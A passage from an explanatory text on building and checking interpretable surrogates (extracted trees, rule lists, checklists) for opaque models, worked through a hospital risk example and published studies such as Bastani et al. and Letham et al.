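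Before any split, 340 of the hospital's 1,000 patients are high risk, so G = 1 − 0.34² − 0.66² ≈ 0.449. A split on age produces 420 older patients, 280 of them high risk (G ≈ 0.444), and 580 younger patients, 60 of them high risk (G ≈ 0.185). CART weights each group by its share of the patients, which gives 0.42 × 0.444 + 0.58 × 0.185 ≈ 0.294. The split therefore reduces the impurity by 0.449 − 0.294 = 0.155. The other two features do slightly worse:

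| First split | High risk among "yes" | High risk among "no" | Reduction in impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 280 of 420 | 60 of 580 | 0.155 |
| High cholesterol | 250 of 370 | 90 of 630 | 0.132 |
| Smoker | 230 of 330 | 110 of 670 | 0.126 |

Age comes first only because of the mix of patients, since the network counts the three features equally. If the builder queried all eight combinations equally often, each feature would reduce the impurity by 0.125 and the choice of first feature would be arbitrary. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, favour greedy splitting partly because it places more relevant features nearer the root. That is true of relevance within the population that supplied the inputs, but age's place at the root does not mean that the network gives it more weight.

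The builder then repeats the calculation within each group. Among older patients, cholesterol reduces the impurity by 0.184 and smoking by 0.151, so the next split is on cholesterol. Among younger patients, smoking does slightly better than cholesterol (0.056 against 0.048). Each leaf takes the label that most of its patients have. If the builder stops at two levels, the leaves are as follows:

| Leaf | Patients | High risk according to the network | Label in the tree |
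|---|---|---|---|
| Older, high cholesterol | 190 | 190 | high risk |
| Older, normal cholesterol | 230 | 90 | low risk |
| Younger, smoker | 160 | 60 | low risk |
| Younger, non-smoker | 420 | 0 | low risk |

Both leaves for younger patients have the same label, so the builder can merge them. This leaves the rule "high risk if older with high cholesterol". The rule omits smoking, although smoking affects the network's output as much as the other features do. As a result, 150 patients get the wrong label.

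### Limiting the size

The two-level tree is poor partly because the builder limited its depth. A depth limit allows every branch to grow equally far, so one of the three splits went to the younger patients, where it changed no label. The builder could instead allow four leaves and always split the leaf that gives the largest reduction over all the patients. After splitting the older patients by cholesterol, this method splits those with normal cholesterol by smoking. The resulting rule is "high risk if older and either a smoker or high in cholesterol". It is wrong only about the 60 younger smokers with high cholesterol.

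With six leaves, the tree reproduces the network exactly:

- Older, high cholesterol: high risk
- Older, normal cholesterol, smoker: high risk
- Older, normal cholesterol, non-smoker: low risk
- Younger, smoker, high cholesterol: high risk
- Younger, smoker, normal cholesterol: low risk
- Younger, non-smoker: low risk

A tree small enough to read can rarely match a larger model exactly. Bastani and colleagues extracted trees from a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. The program scored 200, a tree with 31 nodes (counting questions and leaves) scored 190, and a tree with 7 nodes scored 152.3. But the smallest tree amounts to a rule that a person could remember, which is to push the cart right exactly when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071.

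Deeper trees also give users more to read. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) extracted trees from a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Going from three levels to five raised the agreement between tree and model from 92.1% to 94.8%, but it also raised the average number of rules describing how a person's label could change from about 4 to 14.

### TREPAN

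*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced the query-based approach with TREPAN, an algorithm for neural networks. Many earlier methods had searched for rules in the weights of a network's individual units. Craven's doctoral thesis on the algorithm (1996) instead treats extraction as a learning task in which the network labels the examples. When too few training examples reach a node of the tree, TREPAN generates more that satisfy the conditions on the path to that node and queries the network for their labels.

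A split in TREPAN can be an m-of-n test, which a case passes if at least m of n conditions hold. The hospital's network is equivalent to one such test, "at least 2 of: older, smoker, high cholesterol", so a TREPAN tree could replace the six leaves with two. The algorithm builds these tests greedily, starting with the best single condition and adding others as long as they improve the split. The tests make the tree smaller, but the reader has to count conditions, and a path through several tests such as "at least 3 of these 7" is hard to follow.

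TREPAN also ranks the leaves to decide which one to split next. The priority of a leaf N is

reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N)),

where reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is the share of those cases on which the tree and the network agree. Suppose the hospital's tree has only been split by age, so that older patients are labelled high risk and younger ones low risk. The older leaf has a priority of 0.42 × (1 − 280/420) = 0.14 and the younger leaf 0.58 × (1 − 520/580) = 0.06. These are the shares of patients that the tree mislabels at each leaf. TREPAN would split the older leaf first, so a builder who stops early has already dealt with the leaves that caused the most disagreement.

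### Bastani and colleagues' algorithm

The diabetes tree that Páez discusses comes from *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017). The paper's algorithm needs only the target model's outputs, so it works for any type of model. Each split in the tree uses a single feature.

The algorithm first fits a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs, which treats the patients as several overlapping clusters. Within a cluster, each feature follows its own bell curve, independently of the others. To find the best split at a node, the algorithm draws n new cases that satisfy the conditions on the path to that node and runs the target model on them. It uses the model's predictions to estimate how much each possible split would reduce Gini impurity. It then splits the leaf with the largest reduction, and stops when the tree reaches the chosen size or no split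 helps.

The new cases have to come from the right part of the distribution. Suppose a node admits values of feature i between sᵢ and tᵢ. The algorithm draws from cluster j with a probability proportional to

φⱼ × ∏ᵢ [Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)],

where φⱼ is the cluster's share of all cases, μⱼᵢ and σⱼᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of feature i in the cluster, and Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. For example, suppose 60% of patients belong to a cluster with a mean age of 40 and 40% to one with a mean age of 70, both with a standard deviation of 10. At a node for patients over 50, the first cluster has weight 0.6 × 0.159 ≈ 0.095 and the second 0.4 × 0.977 ≈ 0.391. About 80% of the new cases will therefore come from the second cluster. The algorithm then draws each feature from the part of its bell curve that lies within the node's limits.

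An older method, the "born-again" algorithm, draws cases from the whole distribution and discards those that do not reach a given node. At a node that one patient in 500 reaches, it keeps about 2 of every 1,000 cases, whereas Bastani and colleagues' method can use all 1,000. The difference matters most deep in the tree, where the born-again algorithm runs out of data.

Bastani and colleagues prove that their tree converges to the "exact greedy tree", the one that greedy splitting would produce with unlimited data. For any ε and δ above zero, some number n of cases per node is enough for the extracted tree to agree with the exact greedy tree on at least 1 − ε of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that the distribution is continuous and bounded, and that no two splits tie for best.

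This does not guarantee that the tree will resemble the target model. If the hospital's tree has only two levels, the exact greedy tree omits smoking, and more data would not add it. The guarantee also concerns inputs drawn from the fitted distribution. Because features vary independently within a cluster, that distribution can include patients who could not exist, and a split may partly reflect the model's predictions for them. In the workshop paper, Bastani and colleagues suggest more expressive input distributions for future work.

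### What the diabetes tree revealed

The diabetes forest uses 384 features. Bastani and colleagues trained it on 404 patients of one healthcare provider and kept 174 for testing. They used 1,000 new cases per node to extract trees, including the 31-node tree they later tested on graduate students.

The researchers measured both accuracy and fidelity by the F1 score. If P is the share of high-risk labels that are correct and R is the share of high-risk cases that get the label, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). A label counts as correct if it matches the patient's diagnosis, when measuring accuracy, or the forest's label, when measuring fidelity. The extracted trees had higher fidelity than CART trees and born-again trees at every size they tried. In the workshop paper, a 31-node tree extracted from a different forest, which predicted the recurrence of breast cancer, had a fidelity of 0.957 and an accuracy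 of 0.942, compared with 0.945 and 0.934 for a CART tree.

The diabetes forest itself was a weak predictor, with an F1 score of 0.24. Since 11.8% of the patients had diabetes, labelling everyone high risk would have scored about 0.21 (2 × 0.118/1.118). Because a tree can faithfully imitate a weak model, its readers should not treat its splits as facts about diabetes.

One branch of the tree labels patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low-risk for diabetes if they have any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, and as high-risk otherwise. A physician told the researchers that these diagnoses have no known connection with diabetes risk, but suggested that patients who had them were more likely to have seen a doctor in the past year, and that the doctor may have recommended measures to prevent diabetes. The data fit this explanation. In this group, diabetes was more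 common among patients with no visits in the past year than among those with one, although it otherwise tended to rise with the number of visits. A doctor who trusted the low-risk label might stop the preventive measures that had kept the patient's risk low.

Scores for the influence of single features would have missed this branch, because none of its features ranked among the forest's 40 most influential. Abdominal pain, for example, had a correlation of 0.008 with high risk among all patients, but −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol. This supports Páez's case for explanations that show how features combine.

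Trees can also expose mistakes in training. In the workshop paper, Bastani and colleagues trained a forest to predict whether a cancer would recur within 24 months, and deliberately included the time until recurrence as a feature. They then extracted ten trees with seven nodes each, using different splits of the data. The invalid feature appeared in all ten trees and was at the root of six.

An extracted tree may not show the target model's subtler dependence on a feature. Forests that predicted students' grades had access to gender, which appeared in seven of ten extracted trees, always at the fourth or fifth level. Changing a student's gender altered the forest's prediction by an average of 0.49 points out of 20 in those seven cases and 0.25 points in the other three, so a missing split suggests at most that the effect is small. The workshop paper also shows how to use the trees to identify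 which students are affected. In five of the seven trees that split on gender, they were students with low grades in another class.

### Alternatives to greedy extraction

CART tends to favour features with many possible cut points, because each one offers another chance of a large reduction. If the hospital recorded cholesterol as a number, CART would be biased towards splitting on cholesterol rather than smoking. Mairhöfer and colleagues describe several oracle-coached trees that address such problems. One of them, CTree, chooses the feature by a statistical test before looking for a cut point. It stops when no feature has a significant association with the target's outputs. But a builder who can generate unlimited cases will find even tiny associations significant, so CTree may still need a separate limit on size. Another, SLIM, fits a simple model to each leaf instead of a single label.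 It may need fewer splits, but the reader has to interpret a model in every leaf.

Greedy splitting can also miss an interaction. Suppose a model labels patients high risk if they take exactly one of two drugs that doctors should prescribe together, and all four combinations are equally common. Half of the patients are then high risk, and splitting on either drug leaves the same proportion in both groups, so neither split reduces the impurity. With exact measurements, Bastani and colleagues' algorithm would stop at a single leaf that is wrong about half the patients, although a tree with four leaves would classify all of them correctly.

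An optimal sparse tree avoids this because the algorithm compares whole trees. It might minimise

(share of cases on which tree and target differ) + λ × (number of leaves),

where λ is the price of a leaf. With λ = 0.02, the hospital's six-leaf tree costs 0.12 and the four-leaf tree costs 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14, so the exact tree is better. With λ = 0.04, they cost 0.24 and 0.22, and the four-leaf tree is the best of all. The builder thus has to say how much fidelity a simpler tree is worth.

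Finding the best tree is computationally hard. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) note that exact training under limits on a model's complexity is in general NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Many such problems can still be solved in practice, they add. General-purpose solvers for one large class of them have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. If only a greedy tree is feasible for the full problem, the builder can still compare greedy and optimal trees on a small version to see how much is lost.

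Forests and other ensembles of trees always have an exact surrogate. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Thibaut Vidal and Maximilian Schiffer, 2020) gives an algorithm that finds the smallest single tree with the same output as the ensemble for every input. The older born-again algorithm, despite the similar name, only approximates the target. Vidal and Schiffer's algorithm uses the thresholds in the ensemble to divide the input space into cells within which the output is constant. It then works out the smallest tree for each larger region from the smallest trees for its parts.

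The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of features. Three yes/no features give 8 cells and 27 regions, since each feature can be "yes", "no" or unrestricted. Ten numerical features with five thresholds each give 6¹⁰ ≈ 60 million cells and 21¹⁰ ≈ 17 trillion regions. The algorithm can rule out many regions without examining them, but Vidal and Schiffer proved that the problem is NP-hard. The smallest exact tree may also be far too large to read, partly because it has to match the ensemble even on inputs that never occur, so an exact tree is not necessarily a toy surrogate in Páez's sense.

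A builder can also start from the trees already in the forest. The most representative tree (MRT) is the one with the smallest average distance to the others, where distance can reflect which features the trees use and at what positions. If trees A and B are 0.2 apart, A and C 0.4, and B and C 0.5, the averages are 0.30 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.45 for C, so the builder picks A. Unlike an oracle-coached tree, the chosen tree is part of the target model. But trees in a forest are often deep, and some of their splits use features that have no real effect. The builder can instead grow a new tree, called an artificial representative tree (ART), by choosing at each step the split that brings it closest to the forest.

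MRT and ART can therefore preserve information about which features the forest uses, which training on outputs ignores. Mairhöfer and colleagues stress that two trees can give the same answers using different features, and their comparison of twelve methods found no best one. An examiner who wants to know which features a forest uses has more reason to choose a representative tree than a patient who wants to predict a label does. Neither MRT nor ART works for the hospital's network, because it contains no trees.

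### Reading and querying a finished tree

Every path from the root to a leaf is a rule. An older patient who smokes and has normal cholesterol can follow the six-leaf tree to the leaf "older, normal cholesterol, smoker: high risk" and see which facts led to the label. To find out what would change the label, the patient has to look at the paths to low-risk leaves and work out which of those leaves they could reach. This is easy with six leaves but tedious with sixteen.

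ReasonX, a program by State and colleagues, automates this search. The user describes a person, asks for a second, imaginary person with a different label, and states conditions that relate the two. ReasonX translates each path of the tree into a set of linear inequalities, adds the user's conditions, and discards every contradictory combination. On request, it also finds the point closest to the original person in each remaining region.

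Three paths in the hospital's tree lead to "low risk", but two of them require the older smoker to be younger. If the user specifies that age cannot decrease, only the path "older, normal cholesterol, non-smoker" remains, so the patient would have to stop smoking. If the user also requires smoking status to stay the same, no path remains and ReasonX returns no answer.

ReasonX can work with an incomplete description of a person. State and colleagues illustrate this with a tree that classifies water as liquid if the room temperature and the warming from a heater add up to between 0 and 100 °C. Given only a room temperature of −10 °C, ReasonX can infer that the water is liquid if the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. Similarly, a nurse could ask about an older smoker whose cholesterol nobody has measured. Both possible paths in the tree end in "high risk", so the nurse can predict the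 label without a blood test.

All these answers describe the tree, and the target model may assign a different label. The two-level tree puts the older smoker with normal cholesterol in a low-risk leaf, while the network labels the same person high risk. Searching the tree for ways to obtain a low-risk label would then be pointless, because the tree already assigns one. In a test on 100 people from the income data, ReasonX with a three-level surrogate found an alternative for 96. DiCE, which generates candidates without a surrogate tree, found one for all 100, but its alternatives were much further from the person's actual data.

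ReasonX can check its answers against the target model. If the answer is a range of possible inputs, it samples 10,000 points from the range and reports how often the target model gives the label the tree predicts. For one 41-year-old man with a predicted income above $50,000, the tree implied that the label would change if his capital gains were at most $4,243.50 and his other features stayed within certain limits. The target model gave the changed label for 99.8% of the sampled points. But ReasonX samples evenly across the range and ignores correlations between features, so agreement could be lower for the real people who fall within it.

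An answer can also go out of date when the model is retrained. State and colleagues trained two trees on different halves of the income data to imitate a model before and after retraining. For one person, the first tree required capital gains above $5,095.50 for the higher label, and the second required more than $5,119. Someone who had raised their gains to $5,100 to meet the first threshold would have missed the second.

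State and colleagues designed ReasonX for developers, who write the conditions in Python. A patient would need someone to express a condition such as "my age cannot decrease" as an inequality. The team has not yet tested how well expert or lay users can use ReasonX.

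## Extracting association rules and rule lists from the target model

A tree tests the same feature first in every case, so some of its paths contain conditions that don't affect the prediction. The hospital's six-leaf tree has the path "younger, smoker, high cholesterol: high risk", but the network gives this label to every smoker with high cholesterol, whatever their age. A reader has to compare two branches to notice this. A builder can instead write "smoker and high cholesterol: high risk" as a separate rule and assemble a surrogate from such rules.

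### Support, confidence and lift

Association rule mining comes from research on shopping records. Agrawal and Srikant (1994), in *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules*, define an association rule as an implication X ⇒ Y, where X and Y are non-overlapping sets of items. In their example, 98% of customers who buy tyres and car accessories also have their car serviced. To build a surrogate, one treats feature values such as "smoker" as items, adds the target model's label to each record as another item, and keeps only the rules with a label on the right-hand side.

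Three numbers describe a rule:

- support = the share of all cases that have both X and Y
- confidence = the share of the cases with X that also have Y
- lift = confidence ÷ the share of all cases that have Y

A lift of 1 means that X and Y occur together as often as they would if they were unrelated.

At the hospital, 190 of the 1,000 patients are older and have high cholesterol, and the network labels all of them high risk. The rule "older and high cholesterol ⇒ high risk" therefore has a support of 0.19 and a confidence of 1. Since 34% of all patients are high risk, its lift is 1/0.34 ≈ 2.94.

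| Left-hand side | Patients | High risk | Support | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, high cholesterol | 190 | 190 | 0.19 | 1 | 2.94 |
| Older, smoker | 170 | 170 | 0.17 | 1 | 2.94 |
| Smoker, high cholesterol | 140 | 140 | 0.14 | 1 | 2.94 |
| Smoker | 330 | 230 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 2.05 |
| High cholesterol | 370 | 250 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 1.99 |
| Older | 420 | 280 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 1.96 |

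The three pair rules apply to 190 + 170 + 140 = 500 patients, but this total counts each of the 80 patients with all three features three times. The rules therefore cover 500 − 160 = 340 different patients, which is everyone the network labels high risk. If everyone else is labeled low risk by default, the rules reproduce the network exactly. They also show the interaction missing from the two-level tree, which left out smoking. Smoking alone has a confidence of 0.70, and adding either of the other features raises it to 1.

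Confidence and lift are less reliable when the data contain chance patterns. *New Probabilistic Interest Measures for Association Rules* (Hahsler and Hornik, 2008) studied both measures on real grocery purchases and on simulated purchases with no associations. Confidence depended systematically on how common the left-hand items were, and lift filtered out random noise poorly. Unlike a grocer, who cannot get more data on demand, the builder of a surrogate can query the target model about more cases when a rule rests on only a few, as TREPAN does.

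### Finding the frequent combinations

A rule's left-hand side can require each yes/no feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so 20 features give 3²⁰ − 1 ≈ 3.5 billion possible left-hand sides. *PREF-XAI* (2026) notes that the number of valid rules for even a single case often grows exponentially, especially when features are strongly correlated. Builders therefore set a minimum support and a maximum length. A maximum of two conditions leaves 800 possible left-hand sides for the same 20 features.

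Agrawal and Srikant's algorithm, Apriori, relies on the fact that a combination of items can't be more common than any part of it. Suppose the builder requires at least 100 patients and is looking for rules about high risk:

1. Apriori counts the single items: older (420), high cholesterol (370), high risk (340) and smoker (330). All of them pass.
2. It joins these into six pairs and counts them. The rarest, "smoker, high cholesterol", has 140 patients, so all six pass.
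3. It joins the pairs into four triples. "Older, smoker, high cholesterol" fails with 80 patients. The other three triples, each made up of two features and the high-risk label, pass.
4. The only combination of four items contains the triple that failed, so Apriori discards it without counting it and stops.

The builder then calculates the confidence of each rule from these counts.

Apriori becomes slow when there are many candidates, since 10,000 frequent items produce more than 10 million pairs to check. FP-Growth, which Han, Pei and Yin introduced in *Mining Frequent Patterns without Candidate Generation*, reads the data only twice. It first counts the items, then writes each record as a path with the most common items first. Paths that start with the same items share nodes, which reduces the hospital's 1,000 records to ten nodes. To find combinations that include smoking, the algorithm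 collects the paths that lead to "smoker" and repeats the search within them. Han and colleagues found it about ten times faster than Apriori. Both algorithms return the same combinations if the thresholds are the same.

Raising the minimum support to 0.15 removes the rule about smokers with high cholesterol. The remaining two pair rules then mislabel 60 younger patients, the same mistake the four-leaf tree made. Minimum support removes rules about small groups first, even when the target model always follows them. A builder can avoid this by running the network equally often on all eight combinations of features, which gives each pair rule a support of 0.25.

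### Turning rules into a model

A pile of mined rules is not yet a model, because several rules may apply to one patient and none to another. In an ordered rule list, the first rule that applies determines the label. The following list reproduces the hospital's network:

1. If younger and a non-smoker: low risk (420 patients)
2. Otherwise, if high cholesterol: high risk (250)
3. Otherwise, if older and a smoker: high risk (90)
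4. Otherwise: low risk (240)

This list has five conditions, one fewer than the three pair rules combined, but readers cannot interpret a line without the lines above it. Among all patients, high cholesterol has a confidence of 0.68. On the second line its confidence is 1, because the first line covers the 120 patients who have high cholesterol and neither of the other features. Swapping these two lines would make the list label those 120 patients high risk.

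In an unordered rule set, users can read the rules in any order. The three pair rules form such a set, together with a default label of "low risk". All three apply to the 80 patients with every feature, but they don't conflict because they give the same label. Suppose instead that a set contains "smoker: high risk", with a confidence of 0.70, and "younger: low risk", with a confidence of 0.90. Both rules apply to the 160 younger smokers, so the builder needs a way to choose between them. If the builder chooses the rule with the higher confidence, all 160 are labelled low risk, which is wrong for 60 of them.

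In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) say two rules have "negative overlap" if they make different predictions and some possible case satisfies both. They measured how common this is in rule sets learned by two programs, Orange and Boomer. Among pairs of rules with different predictions, about half overlapped in Orange's sets and 99% in Boomer's. Boomer produces overlapping rules by design, because it combines many of them to make more accurate predictions.

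With weighted rules, every matching rule contributes to the result. A checklist could give one point each for being older, smoking and having high cholesterol, and label anyone with at least two points high risk. This checklist is an exact surrogate for the network and is shorter than any of the lists. But a checklist of single features cannot represent every interaction. The model in the earlier example flags patients who take exactly one of two drugs. To flag those patients, a checklist must give each drug enough points on its own, so it will also flag patients who take both.

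### Bayesian rule lists

Most early methods for building rule lists were greedy, like CART. In *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) instead compared whole lists. They used their method to predict strokes in 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Of these, 1,786 had a stroke within a year of diagnosis. The features were age, gender and 4,146 drugs and medical conditions.

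The method has six steps:

1. **Mine the left-hand sides.** FP-Growth found about 2,200 combinations of at most two conditions that applied to at least 10% of patients.
2. **Favour short lists.** Before looking at the labels, the method gives each list a prior probability. The number of rules follows a Poisson distribution with parameter 3, and the number of conditions per rule follows one with parameter 1, so long lists and long rules start at a disadvantage.
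3. **Measure the fit.** Each patient counts only towards the first rule that applies. A rule that catches a patients with strokes and b without contributes a factor of a! b! / (a + b + 1)!. For ten patients, this is 1/11 if they all have the same label and 1/2,772 if they are evenly divided, so the method favours rules that separate the labels.
4. **Search.** The computer starts from a random list and repeatedly proposes to move, add or remove a rule. It accepts or rejects each change at random, with probabilities that favour lists with a high product of prior and fit.
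5. **Choose one list.** Among the sampled lists of roughly average length and complexity, the method picks the one with the highest product.
6. **Attach the risks.** The estimated risk for each rule is (a + 1)/(a + b + 2).

Letham and colleagues repeated this five times on different parts of the data. One of the resulting lists was:

| Condition | Stroke risk within a year |
|---|---|
| If hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) and over 60 | 58.9% |
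| Otherwise, if cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% |
| Otherwise, if transient ischaemic attack ("mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
| Otherwise, if blocked or narrowed carotid artery without infarction | 15.8% |
| Otherwise, if altered state of consciousness and over 60 | 16.0% |
| Otherwise, if 70 or younger | 4.6% |
| Otherwise | 8.7% |

A 65-year-old with a cerebrovascular disorder has a risk of 47.8%, because the line for people aged 70 or younger applies only when no earlier line does.

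Letham and colleagues compared methods by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who had a stroke above a random patient who did not. The rule lists averaged 0.756, compared with 0.774 for random forests and 0.704 for CART trees. CHADS₂, a score that doctors can add up by hand, reached 0.721, and an extended version with more risk factors reached 0.677. In the study that calibrated the extended score, patients with 8 points had a lower estimated risk (6.7%) than patients with 7 (9.6%). Letham and colleagues suggest from this that adding up risk factors may be the wrong way to model stroke risk.

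### Rules that predict outcomes and rules that imitate a model

Neither these rules nor the bail checklist in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) imitates another model, though Páez gives both as examples of toy surrogate models.

The checklist concerns the decision whether to release defendants until their trial or require bail. Jung and colleagues had 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences, with 64 features each, but used only age and the number of times the defendant had previously failed to appear in court. They fitted a logistic regression, rescaled its coefficients so that the largest was 10, and rounded them to whole numbers:

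| Age | Points | Earlier failures to appear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or older | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

If judges released everyone with fewer than 10.5 points, a 40-year-old who had failed to appear once before (8 points) would be released without bail, while a 24-year-old with the same record (12 points) would need bail. Jung and colleagues estimated that this rule would release 84% of defendants without bail instead of 69%, and that the share failing to appear would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. A random forest that used all 64 features did about equally well.

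Letham and colleagues trained their lists on strokes that patients actually had, and Jung and colleagues trained their checklist on court dates that defendants missed, so neither had a target model. The random forest was only a benchmark, and its similar performance does not show that it agrees with the checklist about individual defendants. Two rules that each release 84% of defendants could require bail from entirely different people, and so disagree about 32% of all defendants.

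By Páez's own definition, then, these are simple predictors, not surrogates. His argument can still hold if he cites them only to illustrate formats that doctors and judges can use, but they are not evidence that such formats can imitate an opaque model. A simple model of bail decisions would count as a surrogate if its target were the judges themselves. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports Dhami and Ayton's finding that small decision trees could accurately model UK judges' bail decisions.

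To turn either method into a way of building surrogates, the builder would have to make several changes:

- **Labels.** The target model's output has to replace the recorded outcome in every case.
- **Cases.** Jung and colleagues could fit their checklist only to defendants whom judges had released, and had to estimate how the others would have behaved. A random forest gives a risk score to every defendant, so a builder imitating it could use all the cases and add invented ones.
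- **Features.** The builder has to offer the surrogate every feature that the target might use. If the forest relied on a feature that is correlated with age, a checklist limited to age and earlier failures could credit its effect to age.
- **Meaning of the numbers.** The figure of 58.9% in the stroke list would become the share of such patients whom the model labels high risk, whether or not they have strokes. State and colleagues make the same point about surrogate trees, where the confidence at a leaf is the tree's fidelity there.

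Letham and colleagues' method might work well on a target model's labels, which contain no noise if the model always gives the same output for the same input. They also tested it on a noise-free task, telling whether X had won from the final board of a tic-tac-toe game. The lists contained exactly the eight ways of getting three in a row and were always right, while CART trees were right 90% of the time. But they had set the prior to expect about eight rules with three conditions each, and although a short list describes tic-tac-toe perfectly, a neural network may not follow any short list.

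*NeuroRule* (2026), which evolves rule sets to imitate neural networks, gives more direct evidence from tests on three clinical data sets. The rules usually levelled off slightly below the network's accuracy, but were usually more accurate than rules that an existing method, EVOTER, evolved from the original data. On cases unlike the training data, they were more accurate than the network. That would be useful for prediction, but it means that the rules disagree with the network on some of those cases and would mislead users about it. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) points out that when the labels come from the target model, any disagreement is a deficiency of the rules, not of the model.

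### Taking rules from a random forest

Every path through a tree is a rule, so a random forest already contains thousands of them. Mairhöfer and colleagues compared several methods that reduce a forest to a few rules, including these three:

- **inTrees** takes rules from the forest's own paths and removes redundant conditions. It then builds an ordered list by repeatedly choosing the rule with the lowest error on the cases that are still uncovered. If two rules tie, it prefers the one that covers more cases and then the shorter one.
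- **SIRUS** grows a new forest and allows only a few cut points per feature, so that the same paths recur in many trees. It keeps the most frequent rules and gives each one a weight of zero or more. Each rule contributes one value if its conditions hold and another if they do not.
- **RuleFit** also grows new trees and turns each path into a yes/no variable. It then fits a regression to these variables and the original features, with a penalty (the LASSO) that sets many of the weights to zero. The remaining weights can be positive or negative.

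SIRUS and RuleFit were designed to predict outcomes. Mairhöfer and colleagues turned them into surrogates by training them on the forest's predictions. inTrees uses the forest's own rules, but it calculates their errors from the observed outcomes, so nothing guarantees that its list will agree with the forest. Still, inTrees had the best average rank for agreement with the forest's predictions across 39 classification data sets.

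Newer work also corrects the probabilities attached to rules. A program that tries thousands of rules and keeps those with the highest confidence will select some that scored well by luck. If a rule covers five cases with the same label, its raw confidence is 1, whereas the formula that Letham and colleagues use gives 6/7 ≈ 0.86. *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) applies a similar correction both during the search and at the end. On 23 data sets, it produced about 39% fewer rules than its predecessor, RuleCOSI+, and much better probabilities, with no detectable difference in classification performance. These are probabilities of the recorded class, not the share of cases in which the forest gives that label.

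### When rules suit better than a tree

Rules work well when several combinations of conditions lead to the same label. A tree can express these combinations only by adding conditions that keep its branches separate. Siala and colleagues call a condition redundant if removing it doesn't change which cases the rules for each label cover. Among classification trees with this kind of redundancy across branches, redundant conditions made up an average of 33% of all conditions in trees from the popular library scikit-learn and 10% in optimal trees. In the hospital's six-leaf tree, "younger" and "normal cholesterol" are redundant in the high-risk paths. Without them, those paths become the three pair rules.

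Rule mining can also find interactions that greedy trees miss, such as the one between the two drugs. A miner directly counts the cases with both drugs, and the builder can write an exact list: "if both drugs, low risk; otherwise, if either drug, high risk; otherwise, low risk". Mairhöfer and colleagues simulated a problem with the same structure, in which two of 20 features determined the outcome. In that simulation, RuleFit agreed best with the forest, closely followed by inTrees and the artificial representative tree (ART).

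A tree is better at covering every patient. The pair rules apply to 340 patients, and the other 660 are low risk by default, so a low-risk patient who asks for the reason learns only that no rule applied. The builder can add rules for low risk, such as "younger and a non-smoker". *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes a surrogate made of rules that never overlap and have no default. A new case that no rule covers triggers an update of the surrogate. Vidal and Ferry describe hybrid models in which rules handle some cases and a black box handles the rest, which remain unexplained.

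Long ordered lists are hard to use as explanations. A patient whose prediction comes from the last line of the stroke list has to know that none of the six earlier lines applied. Siala and colleagues left rule lists out of their study for this reason, citing a proof that it is NP-hard to find a minimal set of features that guarantees a list's answer. A person can still find such a set by hand for a list of seven lines, but probably not for a list of a hundred.

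The number of rules also grows quickly when a model adds up many small effects. A model that requires at least two of three features takes three rules to describe, one that requires at least three of seven takes 35, and one that requires at least five of ten takes 252. A checklist, or a tree with TREPAN's m-of-n tests, can express each of these models in one line.

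## Checking that the surrogate matches the target model

Users of an extracted tree, rule list or checklist need to know how closely it imitates the target model. This fidelity is easier to measure than accuracy, because the target model immediately supplies the answer to compare against for every test case. But a single overall figure can hide serious faults. The hospital's two-level tree, which labels patients high risk if they are older and have high cholesterol, agrees with the network on 85% of patients even though it ignores smoking.

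### Agreement on labels and scores

For models that output labels, the simplest measure of fidelity is the share of cases in which the surrogate and the target give the same label. This share needs a baseline. A surrogate that labels everyone low risk agrees with the hospital's network on 66% of patients and explains nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two models would reach by chance if each kept its own proportion of labels but assigned them independently of the other:

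κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. The network labels 34% of patients high risk and the two-level tree 19%, so pₑ = 0.34 × 0.19 + 0.66 × 0.81 ≈ 0.599 and κ = (0.85 − 0.599) / (1 − 0.599) ≈ 0.63.

| Surrogate | Agreement | Kappa | High-risk patients identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Low risk" for everyone | 66% | 0 | 0% |
| Two-level tree | 85% | 0.63 | 56% |
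| Four-leaf tree | 94% | 0.86 | 82% |
| Six-leaf tree | 100% | 1 | 100% |

The last column shows that the two-level tree never labels a patient high risk when the network does not, but it misses 150 of the 340 patients whom the network labels high risk.

A baseline other than chance is sometimes more useful. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) also measures whether a surrogate improves on a named reference predictor, such as an assumption that users already hold. Suppose the hospital's staff assume that all older patients are high risk. This assumption already matches the network's label for 80% of patients, so the two-level tree improves on it by only five percentage points.

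For models that output scores, such as probabilities, a common measure is

R² = 1 − Σ(sᵢ − tᵢ)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

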